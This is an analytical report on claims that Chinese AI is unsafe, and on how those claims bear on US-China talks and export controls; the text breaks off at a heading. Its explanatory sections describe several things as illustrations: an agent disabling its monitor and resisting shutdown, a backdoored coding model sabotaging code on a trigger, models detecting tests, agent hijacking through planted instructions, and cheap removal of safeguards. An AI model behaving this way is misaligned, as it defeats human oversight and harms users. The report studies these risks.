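# Is Chinese AI a Safety Threat? The Claim, the Evidence, and Its Effects on Cooperation and Export Controls

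## Background: the developers, the testers and the dispute

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Officials in each country often describe the other's AI as dangerous. They have also begun to negotiate about AI, and in 2026 the threats and negotiations happened at the same time.

On July 22 American officials accused Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, of building its new model, Kimi K3, by copying abilities from Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned that sanctions "will be on the table," along with the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts access to American technology. Moonshot replied that its gains came from changes to the model's architecture, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism,"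 according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). Analysts feared that retaliation would prevent a planned dialogue on AI, as Reuters reported in BNN Bloomberg's *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026). In late September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments still agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, as Beijing announced in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Bessent was the American official who had concentrated on the channel before the summit, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

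The July accusation concerned *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. For example, a developer might ask a strong model a million programming questions and train a cheaper one on the answers. The technique is common and often legitimate. American officials object to covert, large-scale extraction, which they call theft. According to AsiaOne, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had linked more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, many of them through fraudulent accounts. That count does not cover Fable 5, which came out in June. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, cited information held by the government for the July accusation.

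### The developers and their models

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes the GPT models. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok. Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes Muse and earlier made Llama.

The best-known Chinese developer is DeepSeek, an offshoot of a Hangzhou hedge fund. Its cheap and capable R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models, and Moonshot makes Kimi. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019 as Zhipu AI. It makes the GLM models, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, according to a profile by CAISI (2026), the US government's testing body. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million.

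Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called its *weights*. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet, while Chinese developers mostly publish theirs. Models with published weights are called *open-weight models*. A hospital in Lyon could download Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, adapt it to its own records and run it on its own computers without Moonshot knowing.

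A company that sells access to its model can watch for abuse, quickly tighten its filters and ban customers. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for copies that people run themselves, and it can't recall those copies. In a summary of its tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) noted that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are.

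Companies seldom explain their motives in full, so the reasons for the split are partly inference, but the commercial logic is fairly plain. OpenAI and Anthropic make money by selling access to their models, and public weights would let competitors host the same models for less. A challenger has less to lose by publishing its weights. Foreign buyers may hesitate to send their data to servers in China, and public weights let them run the model elsewhere. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that the planned release of Kimi K3's weights meant companies and governments could customize the model and run it on their own systems. Publishing also means that a developer short of chips does not have to serve every user itself, and Beijing encourages open-source development.

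Market position seems to explain the pattern better than nationality does. Meta published Llama's weights while it was trying to catch up with OpenAI, but its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, is available only through a hosted service, according to the research group Epoch AI. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but has withheld those of some of its strongest, such as Qwen3-Max. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, two days before it began selling the much stronger GPT-5. So a comparison of Chinese with American models is usually also a comparison of open with closed models, and a weakness found in the Chinese models may come from their openness.

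### How far apart the models are

Chinese models trail American ones, but the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI combines many test results into one score per model and calculates how many months one group trails another. CAISI makes a similar estimate from its own set of tests. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, cites a figure from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence for the percentage difference in performance.

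| Source | Period | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | From 2023 | Chinese models against the American frontier | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 against leading American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Best open-weight models against best closed ones, from any country | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from June 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025 | About 6 months |
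| China Daily | October 2026 | Top Chinese models against top American ones | About 3 percent |

A gap of 3 percent and a lag of six months can describe the same difference in capability. On Epoch AI's index, two models from April 2026, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 151.6 and 159.4, a difference of about eight points, or 5 percent. The standard GPT-5.5, also from April 2026, scored about eight points higher than GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier, in August 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence uses a different measure, so the conversion from percent to months does not carry over exactly.

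Results also depend on the choice of tests. Axios reported that in July Kimi K3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding, the work of building the parts of a website that users see. The same month, British and American government testers found it well behind the best American models at hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). CAISI's DeepSeek estimate included two tests whose questions developers could not have trained on. A model that has learned the answers to well-known public tests will score lower on those two.

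The sources' nationality only partly explains why China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported a narrow gap and an American agency reported a wide one. Bloomberg Intelligence and Stanford University, neither of them Chinese, also found a narrow gap, and Stanford's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March. China Daily also quoted Chinese experts on what their country still lacks, including high-end chips and original research. A lag of four to eight months by mid-2026 fits most of the evidence, with little or no lag on some everyday tasks.

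The gap may widen again. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites anonymous people familiar with the matter, who said that Z.ai had missed its November date for its next flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Z.ai did not immediately comment. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses its computing power abroad, which a US Commerce Department rule has restricted since November 19.

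### The vocabulary of risk

*Safeguards* are the training and filters that developers add to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A model with effective safeguards refuses to explain how to grow anthrax. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets an answer anyway, for instance by presenting the request as a scene in a novel.

An AI agent is a model that uses software to carry out tasks for a person, such as reading and answering email. In *agent hijacking*, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, an email might contain a hidden line telling the agent to forward the user's passwords. Hijacking turns the agent against its user, unlike a jailbreak, which gives the user what they want. A model can be good at resisting one attack and poor at resisting the other, so a test result of "unsafe" is not very informative unless it specifies the attack.

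The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. The dispute between Washington and Beijing mostly concerns the first two. The risk of malicious use, or *misuse risk*, is that people will use a model to cause serious harm. For example, a criminal might have it write software to attack a hospital's computers. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

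*Loss of control*, which Bengio and colleagues class as a malfunction, means that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users in ways they cannot readily stop. It can happen even when nobody is using the system to commit a crime. For example, an agent might disable the program monitoring it because the monitor is slowing down its assigned task, then keep going after its operators try to shut it off. Better filters on users' requests would help little, because prevention depends mainly on how the developer trains, tests and supervises the system. Outsiders can see much less of that work than of a model's answers.

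### Who tests the models, and for whom

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the US Commerce Department. The department also administers the controls on chip exports, and BNN Bloomberg reported that its enforcement bureau is investigating whether Moonshot obtained chips illegally. President Trump's AI Action Plan requires CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. Its other duties include looking for security flaws and foreign influence in "adversaries' AI systems" and helping to advance American leadership in AI.

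Those instructions give CAISI a strong reason to look hard for faults in Chinese models. The faults it reports can still be real, and it has also published findings favorable to Chinese models. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and found DeepSeek V4 more cost-efficient than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. The mandate probably affects which models get a public report more than it affects the results in those reports.

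The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for the British government. Britain has less at stake in the contest than the United States does, but it is a close American ally. The two institutes sometimes work together, as they did on Kimi K3, so their agreement on that model should count as one joint finding rather than two separate ones.

China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It tests models and helps write technical standards. The ministry exists partly to promote Chinese industry, so CAICT has much the same conflict of interest as CAISI, but in favor of Chinese companies.

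Two private organizations also assess companies from both countries. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, studies Chinese work on AI safety, tests models for dangerous abilities and advises developers. It wants more international cooperation and, like any organization in Beijing, must maintain a workable relationship with the authorities. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. It campaigns for strict limits on the most powerful AI, and poor grades for developers in either country help that cause.

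The closest thing to a shared reference is the *International AI Safety Report*, for which UK AISI provides staff. One of its writers works at Concordia AI. The governments listed as nominating its expert advisers include China but not the United States. The report warns that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. This problem affects every tester described here. Governments may soon discuss such problems with each other. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said that testing methods would be shared in the new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

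A *threat portrayal* is a public description of a rival country's AI development as dangerous because of who develops it. Its accuracy is a separate matter from its effects, since even a true warning can ruin a negotiation. This report examines whether the tests, the incidents and the conduct of companies and governments justify portraying Chinese AI this way. It also examines how the portrayal affects safety talks between Washington and Beijing, and the case for keeping advanced chips from Chinese developers.

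## What it means to call a country's AI development unsafe

In April 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees wrote to Airbnb, the home-rental company, about its use of Alibaba's Qwen models in customer service. They warned of "three categories of severe risk", beginning with censorship (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) listed their worries as data security, censorship and distillation. These complaints involve different harms. A data leak would hurt Airbnb's guests. Censorship would mislead people who asked about Taiwan, which few guests would ask customer service about. Covert distillation would hurt American AI developers in a way that Airbnb's guests wouldn't notice.

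People who call a country's AI unsafe usually mean one or more of five things: its models are easy to attack, they help with harmful requests, they may escape human control, their developers take few precautions, or the state will use them for hostile ends. Any one of these can be true while the other four are false.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

Vulnerability to attack is fairly easy to test. Testers give Chinese and American agents the same tasks, try to hijack them, and count how often the attacks work. The claim that Chinese models are more vulnerable is right if attacks work much more often on them than on American models of similar ability, and wrong if the rates are about equal. The people at risk are the model's users and their customers, wherever they live.

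Testers can also count how often a model refuses harmful requests, but a low count doesn't necessarily mean the model is dangerous. A model that supplies a useless recipe for nerve gas fails a refusal test without helping anyone. Bengio and colleagues use the term *marginal risk* for the danger a model's release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. To estimate it, researchers can give one group of people the model and another group only the internet, then compare how far each gets with a task. If the internet group does just as well, it matters little that the model answers. The danger here comes from the user, and the potential victims are other people, including many who have never used AI.

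Escape from human control is much harder to rule out. A model that disabled its monitors against instructions, in a realistic test or in ordinary use, would be evidence for the claim. Good behavior in tests is weaker evidence against it, because some models can tell a test from real use. A lack of reports may only mean that nobody reported the incidents. A model that escaped would endanger people in every country, including the developer's own, so each government has a selfish reason to want the other's developers to prevent an escape.

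The claim about precautions concerns companies rather than models. The relevant evidence is what a developer tests before release, whether it lets outsiders check the results, and what it does when it finds a problem. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, noted that China's leading AI companies published relatively little safety research, unlike American ones, and that much of the Chinese work came from universities. But publications are an imperfect guide, because a company may test without publishing, or publish a policy and ignore it. An inspection that found similar practices in both countries would refute the claim. Carelessness endangers the same people as the first three problems and makes those problems more likely in future models.

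Calling a country's AI development unsafe can also mean that the state might use its models for hostile purposes. That risk depends on the state's intentions, and making the models safer in the other senses could increase it, because an army would prefer a reliable model that enemies can't hijack. Military contracts, laws that compel companies to cooperate, and records of actual operations would all support the claim. No evidence can refute it outright because it is a prediction, but years of restraint or limits that outsiders could verify would make it less likely. The state's rivals are at risk, and so are its own citizens if it uses the models to watch them. Chinese officials can make the same claim about American models, using the same kinds of evidence.

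### Safety, security and *anquan*

English speakers already disagree about how safety differs from security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes them by intent, with safety concerning unintended harm and security concerning deliberate attack. It uses the example of sending a message. A checksum, a short number calculated from the text, lets the recipient detect accidental errors in transmission. But a forger can alter the text and calculate a new checksum, so guarding against forgery requires a code based on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic but easy to hack.

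Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through either malfunction or malicious misuse, and use "security" only for resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks. They would therefore count a jailbreak that produces bomb instructions as a safety failure, whereas Lin and colleagues would count it as a security failure. Official usage has also changed. In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus toward national security and crime. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that most of what companies and lawmakers now call AI safety is security, because it enforces boundaries that developers set and doesn't show that the whole system, including its users, poses an acceptable risk.

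Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, writes that the word can refer to catastrophic risks from AI, ordinary cybersecurity or control of politically sensitive content. Some translators write "safety/security" when the context is ambiguous. For years Chinese leaders promised AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable," and Sheehan thinks they mostly meant national security and sovereign control. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for oversight systems to ensure AI *anquan*. The phrase appeared in a passage on disasters, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while a separate section covered AI-generated content. Sheehan concluded that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, though he couldn't tell which ones.

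The detailed standards are more political. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, examined rules that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025. They name 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. One set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated a generative AI standard that lists more than 30 risks and found that some, including algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, are familiar internationally. CSET's later overview, *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, says that the standards reflect the leadership's concern about objectionable content and that it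 is unclear how far companies will follow them.

Not every Chinese promise of AI *anquan* is about catastrophic risk, though Colville complains that some Western researchers read them that way. Chinese safety work also covers more than censorship, as the 2024 party document and the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 show. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the framework as a comprehensive account of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks and ways to reduce them. Still, a model can pass a Chinese test by refusing to discuss Taiwanese democracy, and that result is almost no evidence of whether it would help someone make a pathogen. By the same test's standard, an American model that discusses Taiwan freely is unsafe because it endangers the party's hold on power.

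### Riskier than what, and whose risk

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model posed "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models." A system card is the test report that a developer publishes with a new model, and alignment risk is the risk that the model acts against its developers' intentions. The quotation gives both the absolute risk and the risk relative to earlier models. A critic could truthfully report only the second half and omit that the risk was very low. Likewise, Chinese models could be less safe than American ones while both were safe enough to answer hotel guests, or while both were too dangerous to release. Relative risk helps a buyer choose between them, but a government deciding whether to allow either needs to know the absolute risk.

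A difference between individual models also doesn't establish a difference between countries. Colville asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 recommended none and gave only statements about the government's efforts to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with praise for official policy. One question to three models is a tiny sample, but it shows that developers under the same rules can build models that behave differently. To attribute a weakness to the country, a tester would need to compare models of similar ability and openness from several developers in each country, and find a larger gap between the countries than within them.

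### Inherent and contingent danger

A danger from a country's AI is *contingent* if better safety practice would remove it, and *inherent* if it comes from the political system and would remain however well the developers worked. Suppose DeepSeek hired Anthropic's whole safety staff and gave them the money and authority to work as they do now. If its models had been easy to jailbreak, they would probably become harder to jailbreak, so that danger is contingent. But DeepSeek would still have to register its models with China's internet regulator and meet the regulator's political standards, and the state would still have power over the company, so any danger that follows from that power is inherent.

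On this test, vulnerability to attack, compliance with harmful requests, poor control and carelessness are mostly contingent dangers. The best candidate for an inherent danger is hostile use by the state. The case that Chinese AI is inherently dangerous therefore has to rest mainly on what the state can and will do. A later section examines that case premise by premise.

Some dangers are partly inherent and partly contingent. If regulators test mainly for political content, companies have less reason to test whether their models help with biological weapons. The political system would then be one cause of the gap in testing, but a ministry could close it with a new rule, without a change of regime. An inherent danger may also be small, and a contingent one may last a long time, because a company that could easily improve its safeguards may never do so.

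The two kinds of danger call for different responses. Sheehan recalls that during the Cold War, the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. Soviet accidents were a contingent danger that better equipment could reduce. The equipment could not prevent a deliberate Soviet attack, so Washington relied on deterrence for that. Shared test methods for AI could similarly reduce jailbreaks or loss of control, but they would do little about a government that meant to use AI against its rivals. To limit that danger, a rival would have to deter the government or restrict what it could build.

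### A simple formula for risk

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. For comparing AI models, a simple version is:

**risk = capability for harm × chance that safeguards fail × exposure**

Capability for harm is how much damage the model could do or help someone do. Exposure is how many people and systems the model reaches and what they allow it to do. The numbers in the table are invented, and exposure is the same throughout.

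| Model | Capability for harm | Chance that safeguards fail | Exposure | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| A, made more capable | 30 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| B, caught up with the original A | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

Model B is less than half as capable as the original Model A, but it is riskier because its safeguards fail five times as often. If A's capability rises to 30 and its safeguards stay the same, A becomes the riskier model. The two are equally risky when A's capability is 20.

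The last row matters for China and the United States because Chinese models trail American ones by some months. When B reaches a capability of 10, its risk score is 5. A scored 1 at that capability but has since reached 30, where it scores 3. B is therefore five times as risky as A at the same capability, but if today's models are compared, either could be riskier, depending on how capable B has become.

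Loss of control can be broken down in much the same way. Bengio and colleagues write that it requires a model that has the relevant capabilities, tends to use them against people's intentions, and operates in an environment that gives it the opportunity. The environment corresponds roughly to exposure, and they describe it by how critical the connected systems are, what resources the model can reach, and what it is permitted to do.

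The formula leaves out several things that can change the ranking, including how many times a person tries. If the original A's safeguards fail on one attempt in ten, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of getting through. B's safeguards almost certainly fail within 20 attempts. A then scores 8.8 and B scores 4, which makes A the riskier model. A company that bans abusers after three attempts keeps their chance with A down to 27 percent, but nobody can ban someone running an open-weight model at home.

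Intent is a bigger omission. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) criticizes a similar formula for terrorism, which multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences. Unlike natural hazards, attackers study the defenses before they strike. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, with 60 percent. The formula suggests that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should spend everything on stopping B, which saves an expected 540,000 lives. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't, splitting the defenses saves 576,000. A criminal who wants help from AI can similarly try several models in private and use whichever one provides it. A government that controls a developer can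 order the company to remove the safeguards instead of trying to get past them.

Failures can also be correlated. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an AI agent with a 10 percent chance of being hijacked this year. If the failures are independent, about 100 companies will have their agents hijacked. If all 1,000 use the same model and one trick works on every copy, there is a 10 percent chance that all of them fail together. The expected number of failures is 100 either way, but the second case could stop payments or deliveries across a country. Louis Anthony Cox made this kind of objection to the terrorism formula in an abstract that appears in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. He also objected that the numbers people put into it are subjective. They are subjective for AI too, since nobody has a scale on which one model's capability for harm is exactly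 three times another's. The formula is useful mainly for finding out which factor two people disagree about.

### Chinese weights on American servers

Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen on service providers' servers in the United States. Its AI assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarizes the House committees' findings. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash, the food-delivery company, had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. The committees also looked at Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

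Running the model in the United States removes most of the worry about data, because guests' messages don't have to go to Alibaba. Other software used with the model could send data abroad, but Airbnb's engineers can check their network traffic for that.

A model's vulnerability to attack, by contrast, comes with its weights. If Qwen is easy to hijack and Airbnb lets it issue refunds, a thief can exploit it just as easily whether the model runs in Virginia or Hangzhou. Airbnb can add its own filters and require a human to approve large refunds. It can also limit the opportunities for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues observe that a customer service chatbot lacks the ways to copy itself that a system with access to cloud computing has. A coding agent that can run commands on a company's computers deserves more caution, whoever trained it.

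The hardest claim to settle is hostile use by the Chinese state. In their November report, the chairmen warned that Chinese models' behavior and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)). One possibility is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. For example, a coding model might write secure software until it saw the name of a particular defense contractor. The suspicion is reasonable, since a state with power over a developer could order a backdoor. But a model with an untriggered backdoor would still pass the tests, so passing them can't refute the claim. To confirm it, someone would have to find a trigger, or a pattern of sabotage that chance doesn't explain. The report also has an annex on Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the Chinese military's cyberspace force. That kind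 of evidence is relevant to Zhipu but doesn't bear directly on Alibaba, whose model Airbnb uses.

The chairmen also told DoorDash in July that growing dependence on Chinese models is a national security concern, though they granted that the models can offer lower costs, more customization and an alternative to a few proprietary suppliers (House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026)). They compared the models to telecom equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. The comparison fits only in part. A company that has built its products around Qwen would have to rebuild and retest them to switch models, which could be slow and expensive, but it wouldn't have to replace hardware on cell towers. Alibaba also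 can't switch off a copy that Airbnb has already downloaded. It could stop publishing new versions, which would affect companies that need to keep up more than those content with the model they have.

### A careful developer with the most dangerous model

In April 2026 Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, meaning that it kept closest to its developers' intentions. In the same system card, the company wrote that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but still put clients in more danger because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* explains that more capable models can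 do more harm if they fail.

Anthropic's two further reasons were that a more capable model often works in ways an ordinary user finds hard to follow, so casual supervision catches less, and that people give it more freedom and check on it less often because it usually does well. Exposure therefore tends to rise with capability, although the table above held it equal. Suppose Model A's developer halves the chance that its safeguards fail, from 0.1 to 0.05, while capability triples to 30 and exposure doubles. The risk still triples, to 30 × 0.05 × 2 = 3.

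Even careful developers can miss problems. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour round of alignment tests before staff could use the model in the company's internal agent tools. It later wrote that it hadn't known how much risk early versions posed when it first used them internally. Its automated tests were poor simulations of the long sessions on networked computers in which the trouble arose. A less careful developer with an equally capable model might have missed more, but a weaker model would have been less able to do damage.

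How a developer releases a model also matters. In September 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to the public, with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is directly available only to vetted users. Both have the same underlying capability, so any difference in risk comes from the safeguards and who has access.

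Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two releases also raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low." It cited greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic is still assessing its own models, but an admission that could drive away customers is more believable than praise would be. Critics can quote that admission, but they would find none from a developer that tested less or published nothing, so comparing companies by what they admit would make the careful ones look worst.

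## How the two countries describe each other's AI

Politicians and companies seldom specify which of the five claims they are making. On September 30, 2025, CAISI published tests comparing several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted." His conclusion covered all AI built outside the United States, including models from the French company Mistral, which weren't in the tests.

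### American officials and companies

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "some authoritarian regimes" had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance and to spread propaganda (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote on X that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article from Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy. By that definition, a Chinese or British standard would be a threat even if it were stricter than the American one.

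On September 8, 2026, Bessent rejected calls to pause AI development. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank. He was predicting how Beijing would respond to American restraint, which isn't evidence that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones, who had not formally paused either.

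AI companies have made similar arguments when asking for favorable policies. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, which was preparing its AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030." Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document, which contrasted American AI with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" and cited China in support of every proposal. Google, in its own submission, described a "global AI competition" that policy would decide.

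One of those proposals was to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. There is a real argument for this, since Chinese developers who could train on any book would have an advantage over Americans who had to pay for each one. But that argument is about capability and would apply equally if China were a democracy, so the word "authoritarian" adds nothing to it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for tighter export controls by warning that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. In a blunter opinion piece for the Washington Examiner, *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift. It's a Trojan horse*, Raleigh (2026) called cheap Chinese models a route to dependency, censorship and geopolitical leverage.

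### The House chairmen's report

Representatives Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the two Republican chairmen who wrote to Airbnb, published *Beijing's AI Playbook* on November 20, 2026, after a seven-month inquiry. Their language was hostile from the start. In April, they said in House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) that the two companies had built products on "Chinese Communist AI models." In the headline of its November release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China said that China was trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

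The inquiry was more substantial than the headline. The committees collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, received classified briefings, and met with federal agencies, companies and academics. They found that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models. According to Bot Mutiny, the best American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese models. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one download may go unused while another serves millions of customers.

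The chairmen attribute this spread partly to state strategy. They cite an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence." They also quote researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding," which means making foreign users so dependent on Chinese technology that it is hard to leave. DoorDash's answers suggest that switching away is still fairly easy. The company had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. It said that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

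Independent researchers found that certain Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. An American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete tools for breaking into computers, at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. Spending an estimated $4,400 could reduce the model's refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. The chairmen also point to breaches at several large South Korean banks in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model (House Homeland Security Committee). Unless the attacker worked for Beijing, the breaches are evidence of misuse rather than hostile use by the Chinese state.

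The chairmen's 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal systems and creating an American open-weight alternative. An American model would avoid the worries about Chinese backdoors, censorship and dependence on Beijing, but it wouldn't fix the weakness that the $4,400 figure illustrates. Its weights would also be published, so a criminal could try to strip its safeguards too, perhaps as cheaply.

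### Chinese officials and state media

Most of the prominent Chinese complaints are about American power, but one is about an American model. The China National Vulnerability Database, a state catalogue of software flaws, reported what it called a backdoor vulnerability in Claude. Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude, according to Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

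The phrase "backdoor vulnerability" could mean a secret way in that Anthropic created deliberately, which would give Alibaba reason to fear espionage, or an ordinary security flaw caused by an engineering mistake. Xiao mentions the finding in a single sentence without technical details, so her account doesn't show which it was. Alibaba also sells models that compete with Claude, so it has a commercial reason to want its programmers to use Qwen.

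Chinese authorities had made a similar accusation about hardware in the summer of 2025, when they summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its chips. Nvidia denied building any. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) argued that whether the charge was true mattered less than the signal it sent, and predicted bans on government purchases and a stronger push for Chinese chips. That may be right about Beijing's tactics, but whether the charge is true still matters a good deal to buyers, such as a Shanghai bank deciding whether to keep the chips.

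The commerce ministry made its charge of "AI hegemonism" in July 2026 in response to the threat of sanctions against Chinese AI companies. Chinese officials have long used "hegemonism" to mean a great power's domination of weaker countries. Xiao adds that the ministry also complained of double standards. Neither complaint was about the safety of American models.

Xi Jinping made a related point that month at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). In the same speech, he said that people must ensure AI stays under human control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) connects this remark to a formula Xi has used since 2014, in which development is the foundation of security and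 security is a precondition of development. Xi named no country, but Washington has justified its blacklists and chip controls on national security grounds. His criticism also applies to his own government, whose AI standards treat some advocacy of human rights as a threat to state power.

State-linked media have been more direct about the planned talks. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Around the start of September, a CCTV post attacked Anthropic and said that negotiators should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and that Washington should prove any rules bind its own companies before asking China to restrict its models. The post suggested investigations and third-party audits. The Center for American Progress replied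 that some of this was already happening, since US state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require audits from 2028.

### Sorting the statements

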